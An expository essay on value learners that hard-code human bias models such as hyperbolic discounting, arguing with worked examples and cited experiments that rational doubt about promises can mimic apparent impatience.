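# Preference learners with built-in bias models, and the sensible behavior they misread

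## How a value learner builds in a human bias

A preference learner, which some researchers call a "value learner", is a program that works out what people value from what they do. It can learn from the routes drivers take, the shows viewers finish, or the votes paid raters cast for one chatbot answer over another. From this data it builds a reward function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person values it. Other software can then use the reward function to plan a trip, for instance, or choose what to recommend next.

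Machine-learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning because it looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that scores well on a given reward function. Economists have done much the same since the 1980s and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

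People make mistakes, and a program that assumes every action reflects what the person wants will treat those mistakes as preferences. Some designers therefore build in a model of human error. They pick a bias from the psychology literature, such as a weakness for immediate rewards, write it as an equation, and have the program correct for it when inferring preferences. This works well if the model is right, but the behavior attributed to several of the best-known biases can also have a sensible explanation. Someone who takes a smaller reward today may have poor self-control, or may have good reason to doubt that the larger one will arrive. A program with the bias built in will attribute both people's choices to poor self-control.

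### Values and the behavior model

Nobody observes values directly. To get from actions back to values, a preference learner needs a behavior model: an assumed rule that turns a person's values and beliefs into actions. Some papers call this the planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each situation. With such a function in hand, the learner can apply Bayes' rule:

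P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

The behavior model supplies the first factor on the right, so the same actions yield different values under a different behavior model. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the behavior model assumes that people know everything relevant, the learner may infer that the person likes walking. If the model allows for ignorance, the learner can infer that the person wanted a drink. Their other example is a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe in it, have picked up the wrong pill, or like the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

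The usual behavior model is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 100%. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, uses the two-option version of this model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering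 Rationality*, point out that developers typically hold β constant, which treats all human error as uniform noise.

Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit, but they assume that the person always chooses the best option given circumstances the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random to the observer. Machine-learning papers more often attribute the randomness to the person, and some treat it as plain error. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations can give the same choice probabilities. So even the simplest behavior model's fit to the data does not show whether people are making mistakes or have reasons the observer cannot see.

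### Why noise cannot explain a smoker

Random errors average out over many choices. Someone who prefers tea but sometimes orders coffee by accident will still order tea more often, so a learner that counts orders will get the preference right.

A systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the standard example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. If each day is a separate choice and abstaining is worth more to this person, Boltzmann rationality makes abstaining at least as likely as smoking. The chance of smoking on any given day is then at most one half, which it reaches only if the person chooses at random. A full year of daily smoking therefore has a probability of at most (1/2)^365, which is less than one in 10^109. If smoking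 is worth more, the same year has a probability close to one. That ratio outweighs any sensible prior, so the learner will infer that the smoker prefers smoking, become more certain with every cigarette, and correctly predict tomorrow's cigarette.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a milder case through two learners. Their simulated person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work subtracts one unit of utility, finishing adds a reward of unknown size, and each day of delay subtracts a small amount more. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but the simulated person waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that allows only for random noise was very confident that the person cared less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When the person did the task, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started,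 because the learner could explain the whole sequence only by assuming heavy noise. A second learner, which allowed for a bias toward immediate comfort as well as noise, never became confident that the person did not care about the task.

### Writing the bias down

Chan and colleagues describe a general method for building in a bias by changing one part of the equation that defines ideal planning. In that equation, the value of a situation is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, averaged over what might happen next. Inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist, passing rewards through a function that enlarges losses produces someone loss-averse, and shrinking the weight on the future produces someone short-sighted. A number sets the strength of each change.

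Their simulations also give the best argument for building in a bias. A learner that treated a biased person's mistakes as random errors could do worse than one that kept its initial guess and inferred nothing. A learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than the one that assumed random errors.

Evans and colleagues had worked out one such model in detail five years earlier, and it remains the clearest example. Their bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the degree of impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are pushed back by thirty days, the $100 counts as $3.23 and the $110 as $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. But when the thirtieth day comes, the choice is again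 between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100 despite having learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. An exponential discounter, who multiplies by the same factor for each day of delay, never reverses in this way, because the ratio between the payments' discounted values stays the same however far off they are.

What a hyperbolic discounter does over a sequence of steps depends on self-knowledge. A naive agent expects to keep its present priorities. A sophisticated agent foresees its own reversals and plans around them. In the model, each agent scores an action a at delay d as

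EU_d(a) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + the expected score, at delay d + 1, of the action that follows

where U is the undiscounted utility, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a noise parameter α in the role of β. The two types differ only in how they predict the action that follows. The naive agent predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if its future self would weigh things from today's vantage point. The sophisticated agent sets the delay to zero, which is how the future self will really choose.

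In the paper's running example, Alice, who is naive, sets out for lunch at a vegetarian cafe. One donut store, D1, is near her starting point, and another, D2, is on the short route to the cafe. Each place gives some utility on arrival and a further amount, positive or negative, one step later. Suppose for illustration that k = 1, that a donut gives 10 units on arrival and −4 a step later, and that the cafe gives 3 on arrival and 12 a step later. At the start, D1 is four steps away, D2 five and the cafe seven. The cafe is then worth 3/8 + 12/9 = 1.71, D1 is worth 1.33 and D2 is worth 1.10, so Alice heads for the cafe. Four steps later, D2 is one step away and the cafe is three. The donut is now worth 10/2 − 4/3 = 3.67 and the cafe 3/4 + 12/5 = 3.15, so Alice stops for a donut.

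Beth has similar preferences and is sophisticated. She foresees that she would end up at D2 if she took the short route, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. If the detour takes nine steps, the cafe is still worth 1.39 to her at the start, a little more than D1. An observer with no concept of temptation would find both walks odd, because Alice passed up a nearer donut for a farther one and Beth took the longer route for no visible reason.

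The learner works backwards from an agent's actions to the beliefs, preferences and biases behind them. Evans and colleagues describe a possible agent by five components: its beliefs about the world p(s), its utilities U, its type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its impatience k and its noise α. They give each component a uniform prior over a bounded range, divide the possibilities into a grid, and compute how likely the observed walk is under each combination. From Alice's walk, the learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donuts.

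Beliefs could also explain the behavior. Alice may not have known that D1 was open. In a version of Beth's walk where a noodle shop along the way is closed, she may have wanted noodles and found out too late. The learner can account for these innocent explanations because its designers thought to include them.

The main result concerns three walks by the same agent, two ending with donuts and one at the cafe. A learner without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The full learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. One of the walks looks like Beth's careful detour, and someone who goes out of their way to avoid donuts would probably prefer not to want them.

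This reverses the naive count, but not by much. If the learner began with the same range of utilities for both places, its probability started at one half, and the three walks moved it nine percentage points. The figure also rises as the designers lower the prior probability of very noisy behavior.

The paper then reports experiments on whether people make the same inferences. In the first, 120 participants rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. But these participants already knew that the walker had accurate information, which ruled out ignorance as an explanation. They had also watched two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, which made a simple taste for donuts a less plausible explanation.

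The second experiment left both open. Participants saw no earlier walks, weren't told what the walker knew, and wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations in each case, and two innocent explanations, false beliefs and ordinary preferences, ranked above the bias of time inconsistency. One participant wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location." For this report, that ranking is the paper's most interesting finding.

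In the third experiment, 50 participants judged the three walks together, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, thought that the walker preferred the cafe. The paper cites this as a sign of agreement with the learner's 0.59, but the support is rather weak because the margin of error includes an even split. None of the three experiments can show that the learner found the walker's true preferences, because a walker in a drawing has only the preferences that somebody stipulates. The experiments show that the learner's guesses resemble human guesses, and the paper lists a better standard of evaluation among its priorities for further work.

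### How much does the designer fix?

To hard-code a bias is to fix it in advance so that the learner cannot revise it from data. There is more than one way to do this, and what can go wrong depends on the method.

The strictest way is to fix both the form of the bias and its strength. For example, the learner might assume that everyone discounts a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), with k = 1, and infer only the reward function. If a person with a milder bias, k = 0.2, chooses 100 units now over a reward one day away, the later reward is worth at most 120 units to her. The learner leaves open any value up to 200 because it overestimates how steeply she discounts.

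A more flexible learner keeps the formula and infers k from each person's behavior. This is a considerable improvement because the data can push k to zero for people who do not have the bias. But the data cannot change what k represents. If someone prefers earlier rewards because later ones often fail to arrive, and the learner has no other way to represent this, it will infer a larger k and treat a well-founded doubt as a lapse of self-control.

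A designer can also offer a fixed menu of agent types and let the data choose among them. Evans and colleagues do this and infer k and α as well, so their learner is among the more permissive ones. But it still can't infer a type that is missing from the menu. Their menu leaves out a person who prefers sooner rewards at a steady exponential rate, because an agent in their model either does not discount at all or discounts hyperbolically. It also has nothing between complete naivety and complete sophistication. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) analyzes a person between those extremes, who underestimates his own impatience and blames its effects on other things. In many stable situations he eventually predicts his own behavior well, and so passes existing tests for sophistication, yet he acts more impatiently than a truly sophisticated person would. A learner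 that can choose only between the naive and sophisticated types would probably misclassify him.

Giving the learner more bias models to choose from helps, but it takes more computation and data. The alternative is to learn the behavior model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tried this, with mixed results.

### Subtracting a bias or keeping it

Calling Alice's impatience a "bias" assumes that it isn't part of what she values. The lunch model makes this assumption by leaving discounting out of the utilities U and putting all of her impatience in the behavior model. A program designed to help her would then subtract the bias by maximizing U, which means steering her to the cafe. The designer could instead have treated the pull of the nearby donut as part of what Alice values. Her walk would be the same, but the program would buy her the donut.

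The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that a program that only predicts people accurately can do no more than imitate them. To make better decisions than they do, it needs a model of their mistakes to identify which parts of their behavior to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes, "it's the main affair." More accurate prediction can't replace this model, because the behavior being predicted includes both good and bad decisions.

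The post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a man bidding on chocolate at an auction. He values his favorite kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and the man bids €10 above his value after hearing 60 and €10 below it after hearing 0. Exactly the same bids could come from what psychologists call anchoring, which seems an obvious bias to subtract, or from a man with no bias who gets €10 worth of satisfaction from naming prices close to numbers he has just heard.

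The next step in the example is harder to dismiss than this one, which relies on a taste that nobody thinks people have. The announcer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Suppose that the pleasant word adds €10 to a bid and the unpleasant one takes €10 off. Before anchoring, a man who prefers dark chocolate will then bid €40 for milk and €30 for dark, just like a man who prefers milk chocolate and does not care about the words. Which chocolate he gets now depends on whether the designer built in a bias about words.

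Economists have debated the same procedure under the name of preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it presupposes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell. In one of their examples, a field experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more Mars bars and fewer apples than those who chose just after lunch, for delivery at the same hour. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what one should eat next week, so the difference suggests a mistake, but it does not show whether the mistake is the apple or the Mars bar. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, a customer who ends up paying more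 has made an error, because the choice can be checked against an objective ranking, which does not exist for the snacks.

Designers should still subtract biases, because the opposite error is just as real. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn about systems that mistake an irrationality for a value and then optimize for it. Designers therefore need a way to tell the two apart. In a comment on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Rohin Shah suggested that a bias is something the person would be happy to lose. He would accept a well-designed change to himself that removed his biases, though he conceded that "well-designed" hides a lot of complexity. This test gives the right answer for the smoker, and it would presumably also classify anchoring on random numbers as a bias, which almost everyone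 agrees it is, according to the post *Three anchorings*. The result is much less clear for Alice, who might be glad to lose her weakness for donuts on Monday and miss it by Friday. A learner that only observes behavior also can't apply the test, because it can't ask her whether she would be happy to lose that weakness.

### The argument against hard-coding

The argument against building in a fixed bias model depends on four premises, which have to hold for one bias at a time.

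Premise 1: The bias model fits the behavior.

Premise 2: In some common situation, a reasonable person without the bias would behave the same way.

Premise 3: The two readings call for different help.

Premise 4: The data available to the learner do not tell the two readings apart.

A preference learner with this bias model hard-coded will sometimes correct people who made no mistake, and more data of the same kind will not prevent this.

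Hyperbolic discounting fits procrastination well, including the case of the person who leaves a paper until the ninth day, as premise 1 requires. But a good fit is easy to get. Rawat and Rust note that one can always set a person's rewards equal to the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities, which fits the choices perfectly but generally gets the rewards wrong.

The innocent explanation for premise 2 is that the work is harder on hectic days than on quiet ones, so a perfectly consistent person may wait for a quiet day. Steinhardt and Evans rule this out by assuming the work is equally hard every day, which is rarely true of real schedules. A program that presses someone to start today helps her if she is procrastinating, but if she is waiting for a quiet day, it makes her do the work when it is hardest.

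Premise 4 has unusually strong support here. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, imagine an analyst who knows the exact probability that a person finishes a task on each day before a deadline, which is more than any real data set offers. They use a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting in which everything later than today counts for a fixed fraction of its normal weight, so a fraction of 1 means no bias. They prove that for any such fraction, and any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of daily costs and benefits produces exactly that pattern. The result covers both fully naive and fully sophisticated people. Without further assumptions about the costs, the analyst learns nothing about the bias. In one of their examples, a consistent person and a person with a fraction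 of 0.7 face different costs and behave almost identically in every period.

In practice analysts do make assumptions about costs, and Heidhues and Strack show that these can make an unbiased person look biased. They simulate a person with no bias whose costs follow a uniform distribution, then let an analyst assume some other standard distribution with the correct average and spread. The estimated fraction ranges from 0.561 to 0.819, depending on the distribution assumed. All of these estimates imply a substantial bias, and some fit so closely that an analyst with limited data would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

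*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behavior of people who discount the future non-exponentially generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to determine what would be best for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) addresses the wider problem of a person whose rationality is entirely unknown.

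Still, premise 4 is about particular data, and it can fail when the analyst has better data. Suppose the analyst also learns, in each period, how much the person would pay to keep the option of waiting. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five periods of such answers reveal nothing useful, but twenty are enough to identify the bias, provided the analyst already knows that the person does not otherwise discount the future.

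The other premises can fail too. Some biases may have no innocent counterpart common enough to matter, and sometimes the same help is appropriate under both readings. The whole argument probably fails for the smoker. He tells people that he wants to quit, and a learner with access to those statements has evidence against the innocent reading. His purchases alone would never provide that evidence.

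## Impatience: hyperbolic discounting or an uncertain hazard

The discount formula behind Alice's visit to the donut store, 1/(1 + kt), can describe sensible caution as well as weak self-control. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) that a patient, perfectly consistent person should discount a promise by the same formula if she doesn't know how reliable it is. She is the kind of person premise 2 requires, a reasonable one who makes the same choices as a biased one, although anyone who watched the two for long enough could tell them apart.

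### How doubt produces a hyperbola

A promised reward can disappear before it arrives, for example because the debtor goes broke or the shop closes. The hazard rate λ is the chance per day that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives t days with probability exp(−λt). A person with no other reason to hurry will multiply the reward's value by this probability, which makes her an exponential discounter. At λ = 0.2, she discounts it by 18% for each day of delay.

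Now suppose that the hazard is constant but she doesn't know what it is, because the promise comes from a stranger. She has to average the survival probability over all the hazard rates she considers possible. Sozou's case uses an exponential prior with mean k, which makes low hazard rates the most likely and very high ones rare:

f(λ) = (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)

The chance that the reward survives t days is then

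∫ exp(−λt)·(1/k)·exp(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic formula, and k, which the designer of a preference learner would interpret as a degree of impatience, is now the average hazard rate that the person expects. With other priors the curve is only approximately hyperbolic, as Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, explain.

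The averaging makes a large difference at long delays. A promise with a known hazard of 0.2 per day has a 0.25% chance of lasting thirty days. If the hazard is uncertain but averages 0.2, the chance is 14%, because the stranger may turn out to be very reliable. Unreliable strangers greatly affect the comparison between today and tomorrow, but they hardly affect the comparison between day 30 and day 31, because almost all of them will have defaulted by then.

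Sensible behavior can also produce this curve for reasons other than doubt. Story and colleagues derive it from simple interest. Money that earns a fraction k of the original sum each day, without reinvestment, grows by a factor of 1 + kd in d days, so a payment d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value now. Another derivation starts from the income a person misses while waiting. Their example is a lawyer, paid by the hour on weekdays, who buys a dull sandwich on Tuesday and queues for a better lunch on Saturday. A learner trained only on the weekday lunches might mistake the lawyer's choice for a bias toward immediate rewards.

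### What a surviving promise teaches

The doubter and the hyperbolic discounter part ways once time passes. If the promise is still good after s days, that is evidence of a low hazard. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hazard rate is now proportional to

exp(−λs)·exp(−λ/k) = exp(−λ(s + 1/k))

This is another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + ks). The expected hazard has fallen, and the chance that the reward lasts t more days has risen to

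(1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + t))

The numerator is the same for every future reward, so it cancels when the person compares two of them. If she preferred the later one at the start, she still does. A hyperbolic discounter instead applies the original formula afresh each day.

The choice is between $100 and $110 a day later, with k = 0.2 per day. The table gives the value of each payment to a hyperbolic discounter and to a person who updates her beliefs.

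| | Today: $100 now or $110 tomorrow | Today: $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 | On day 30: $100 now or $110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter | 100 against 91.67: takes $100 | 14.29 against 15.28: plans to wait | 100 against 91.67: takes $100 |
| Updating person | 100 against 91.67: takes $100 | 14.29 against 15.28: plans to wait | 100 against 106.94: waits |

On the first day, nobody could tell the two people apart by their answers to questions of this kind, however many they answered. On day 30, the updating person's expected hazard is 0.2/7, or about 0.029 per day. The $110 now has a 97% chance of arriving, so she waits as planned.

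Suppose a helper with hyperbolic discounting built in sees only the first day's answers and forces the person to wait for the $110 tomorrow. If she does have the bias, and her impatience is not part of her values, she gains $10. If she was doubting the promise, she gives up $100 for a payment with an expected value of 110/1.2 = $91.67, a loss of $8.33. So the right help depends on which reading is correct, as premise 3 requires. The loss assumes that her doubts are justified. A helper that knew the stranger was solvent could tell her so, and she would then choose to wait.

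Holding her to her own plan on day 30 is much safer. It stops the hyperbolic discounter from switching and doesn't affect the updating person, who was going to wait anyway. It would hurt only if she had learned something bad about the promise in the meantime.

Skalse and Abate give a slightly more complex example, in which a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise at the next step (−16), and enjoy the benefits at the step after that (+30). Going home ends the episode with no further gain or loss. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and buys the membership. One step later, exercising for the later benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

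An updating person might fear that the gym will close or that she will have to move away. If she expects a hazard of 1 per step on average, she starts with the same discounts and also buys the membership. When nothing has gone wrong after one step, the expected hazard falls to 1/2, and the benefits have a 2/3 chance of arriving. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4, so she does it. A learner that assumed noiseless hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 could explain this only if the benefits were worth more than 32 to her, so it would rule out the true value of 30. If it allowed for noise, it would still tend to overestimate the benefits.

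Skalse and Abate also restate a classic theorem that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent kind. The theorem covers people who apply the same function of delay every time they make a choice, so it doesn't rule out consistency in the updating person. Her function changes as she learns, by exactly the amount needed to preserve her plans.

None of this depends on the exponential prior. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that a Bayesian sticks to her plans under any pattern of hazard, as long as her pure time preference (the discounting that would remain if nothing could go wrong) is exponential. Such a person is less impatient about distant delays than near ones if and only if the hazard she expects falls over time.

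The hazard a person expects can fall even if the real danger is rising. Sozou's hazard stays constant, but Halevy needs this result for mortality because the risk of death increases with age. In Halevy's model, people do not know how frail they are, and each year they survive makes it less likely that they are very frail. With an exponential prior, this learning outweighs the effect of aging if the danger grows at a rate lower than the hazard the person expected at the start. In the $100 example, a promise could become riskier at a rate of up to 0.2 per day and still produce the static pattern.

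His simplest case has two kinds of promises, those that people keep and those that they break. Suppose that 10% are broken. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $99, and the person takes $100 today. If the choice is between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, the two are worth $90 and $99, and she plans to wait. If the $100 does turn up on day 30, she knows that this promise is the kind people keep, and she waits for the $110. At the start, she gives everything later than today nine tenths of its normal weight. Cheung (2024) reserves the term "present bias" for this pattern, in which impatience is greater for the present than for all future periods, and separates it from impatience that declines gradually with distance, which doubt can also produce.

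### Which reversal needs explaining?

Whether doubt explains hyperbolic discounting depends on which of two observations the term means. In a static reversal, a person gives both answers at one sitting, like the first day's answers in the $100 example. In time inconsistency, she comes back on day 30 and changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that researchers use the same term for both and that Sozou's result concerns only the static kind. Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting*, also separate the two and note that most experimental evidence rests on one or the other.

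Tax returns are an example of the second kind. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes they put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite. If the task hasn't gone away by late March, for example through a repeal of the tax laws, the expected hazard is lower, and the person should be even more determined to finish early. This slightly overstates the prediction. The ratio between the two discounts stays constant, as the derivation above shows, so the preference doesn't strengthen in relative terms. But their objection still holds, because it only requires that the preference not reverse.

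Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves a formal version of the objection. He assumes that a good available today is certain and that the chance of receiving a promised good falls steadily toward zero the later it is due. Under these assumptions, people who maximize expected utility must be dynamically consistent, whatever the shape of the decline. He concludes that a changing hazard combined with ordinary expected utility cannot explain time inconsistency. Halevy would agree, since he offers his model as an account of people who are time consistent.

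One way an explanation based on doubt could still work under the theorem is to drop expected utility. Many people give extra weight to certainty, so a small risk bothers them more when the alternative is a sure thing than when both options are unlikely. Economists call this the certainty effect. In the $100 example, the chances at the start are 14.3% for the $100 and 13.9% for the $110, and the difference seems negligible. On day 30 the choice is between a certain $100 and a 97% chance of $110, and someone who overweights certainty may take the $100. Saito proves that in his setting, when time is continuous, people show the certainty effect if and only if they have a bias toward the present.

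This person does abandon her plan, so a learner that classified her as time inconsistent would be right, but it could still give her the wrong help. A credible guarantee of payment would remove her reason to switch, whereas Alice would eat the donut however certain she was of the cafe.

Switching from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one can also be sensible when the timing is uncertain. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and either might ripen early. For illustration, suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 calories and due on day 10. From the start, each bush has an 8% chance per day of ripening early, and crows arrive at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At first the blackberries are worth 72 calories in expectation and the raspberries 68, so the bird watches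 the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 4, much of the chance of an early blackberry harvest has passed. The raspberries are now worth 91 calories and the blackberries 87, so the bird should switch.

An observer who knew only the due dates would conclude that the bird discounts hyperbolically, but the bird gains by switching. This is a more serious problem for a preference learner than Sozou's result, because even observing someone over time may not reveal whether a reversal is a mistake. Dasgupta and Maskin allow that some reversals are mistakes. They suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to typical situations, and that these urges mislead them when the timing of rewards is unusual. A payment with a fixed date seems likely to be such a case.

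### Do people wait longer for promises they trust?

If doubt contributes to impatience, people who trust a promise less should discount it more. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested this on 31 students at the University of Tokyo. The students chose between smaller sums immediately and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years, all hypothetical. They then stated, as a percentage, how sure they were of getting the money at each delay. Their confidence followed a hyperbola more closely than an exponential curve, and the students whose confidence fell fastest also discounted most steeply.

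Both results fit Sozou's account, but Takahashi and colleagues conclude that doubt does not explain the discounting. They calculated how heavily each student marked down a reward for a given amount of doubt, and this measure did not correlate significantly with how steeply the student discounted delays. But in Sozou's original model, everyone marks rewards down by exactly the probability of losing them. The measure would then be the same for every student and couldn't correlate with anything, so the missing correlation is weak evidence against him. The favorable results are not strong evidence either, because the money was imaginary and the students rated their confidence after choosing, when they may have been looking for reasons for their choices.

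Experiments that change how reliable a promise seems give better evidence, and researchers have run several with children. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait up to 15 minutes for a second. They waited an average of 734 seconds in the baseline condition, 535 after experiencing failed commitments with bad outcomes, and 394 after experiencing failed commitments with good outcomes. Both groups that had experienced failed commitments waited significantly less than the baseline group. A general bad mood after a disappointment is a poor explanation for the shorter waits of children whose experience ended well.

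A promise can also make children wait longer. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* reports an online experiment in which five- and six-year-olds depended on a partner who also had to resist a treat. They held out longer when the partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. Halevy cites a 1956 study by Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenter had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise.

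A learner that fitted a value of k to each of these children would have found large differences in impatience between groups that differed only in what adults had recently done, and would have been wrong to attribute them to self-control. The experiments do not show how much impatience would remain with a perfectly reliable adult. Even in the baseline condition, the average child stopped short of the full 15 minutes, and four-year-olds waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds (644 seconds against 457). Growing self-control would explain the age difference as well as growing trust would.

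Simulations in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* (Burk and Averbeck, 2023) bear on what happens if a helper removes a person's impatience but leaves their beliefs alone. The agents chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one several steps away, which could be lost at each step. A patient agent multiplied future rewards by 0.99 per step and an impulsive one by 0.6. When both expected the reward to survive each step with probability 0.99 but the real probability was 0.55, the impulsive agent earned more. The patient agent chose the delayed reward every time, although only about one in six rewards three steps away would arrive.

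When the agents were too pessimistic, expecting 0.55 when the true figure was 0.99, the patient agent earned more. So impulsiveness helped because it offset misplaced confidence. A helper that corrected only the impulsiveness would leave an overconfident person worse off. It might also be unable to distinguish the two biases, since, as Burk and Averbeck note, a misjudged risk can be mathematically indistinguishable from a lower discount factor.

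### Following the same people for several weeks

The table with the $100 and $110 suggests asking people the third question, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked it of first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, the students stated the smallest sum they would accept instead of $100 if they had to wait a week longer for it, once with the $100 available immediately and once with it available in four weeks. In week 4 they faced the choice again, with the $100 now immediate. They also answered the same questions about $10. Halevy used weekly classes that the students had to attend anyway, so that collecting a later payment would take no extra effort and they would have little reason to fear a default. A second experiment used a five-week gap and did not tell students in advance that they would choose again.

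A hyperbolic discounter demands more for waiting in the first question than in the second, then returns to the higher figure in week 4. An updating doubter gives the same first two answers but keeps to the lower figure in week 4. The counts below are for the $100 questions. Answers less than a dollar apart count as the same.

| Pattern of answers | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
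|---|---|---|
| Same answer to all three questions | 41 | 22 |
| Hyperbolic: static reversal, and plan abandoned | 3 | 5 |
| Updating: static reversal, and plan kept | 8 | 1 |
| No static reversal, but a different answer later | 25 | 12 |
| Other patterns | 40 | 19 |

Out of 176 students, eight behaved like the hyperbolic discounter and nine like the updating person. The classification makes no allowance for noise, so some students of either type must have been misclassified because of carelessness or rounding. But there would have to be a lot of noise for either type to be typical. The average student in the first experiment demanded $103.68 for an immediate one-week wait and $104.21 for the same wait starting four weeks later, which is not a static reversal.

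The static reversal may have disappeared because Halevy had removed the doubt. The design included a partial check on this. Half of the groups in the first experiment started a week later, after watching some classmates receive their money, which should have increased their trust. Their average answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Perhaps everyone already trusted the experimenters, leaving little doubt to remove.

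The 37 students in the fourth row are a problem for both readings. In week 0 they showed no sign of hyperbolic discounting, since they demanded the same amount for a week's wait in the near and the more distant future. Yet 28 of them became more impatient when the date arrived. Updating on an uncertain hazard can't produce this, because it preserves plans. Halevy suggests that some students were simply short of cash. On at least one occasion, 25 students in the first experiment took the immediate $100 at every price offered, and only four of them gave the same answer in both weeks. Being short of cash in week 4 is a good reason to take the money, but a learner with a fixed k can't represent it. Even without these students, though, 15 of the 53 who had shown no static reversal were time inconsistent.

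Other longitudinal experiments fit the hyperbolic model no better. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people who change their minds will mostly switch to the sooner reward. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) found that switches toward the sooner and the later reward were equally common. In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) found many reversals and a demand for flexibility, and neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain people's behavior.

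### Changes of mind and the demand for commitment

People rarely consume money immediately, which makes it an odd test of temptation. Some economists therefore prefer to study food or work, where the evidence for present bias looks stronger. In a snack study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose it when unexpectedly allowed to choose again.

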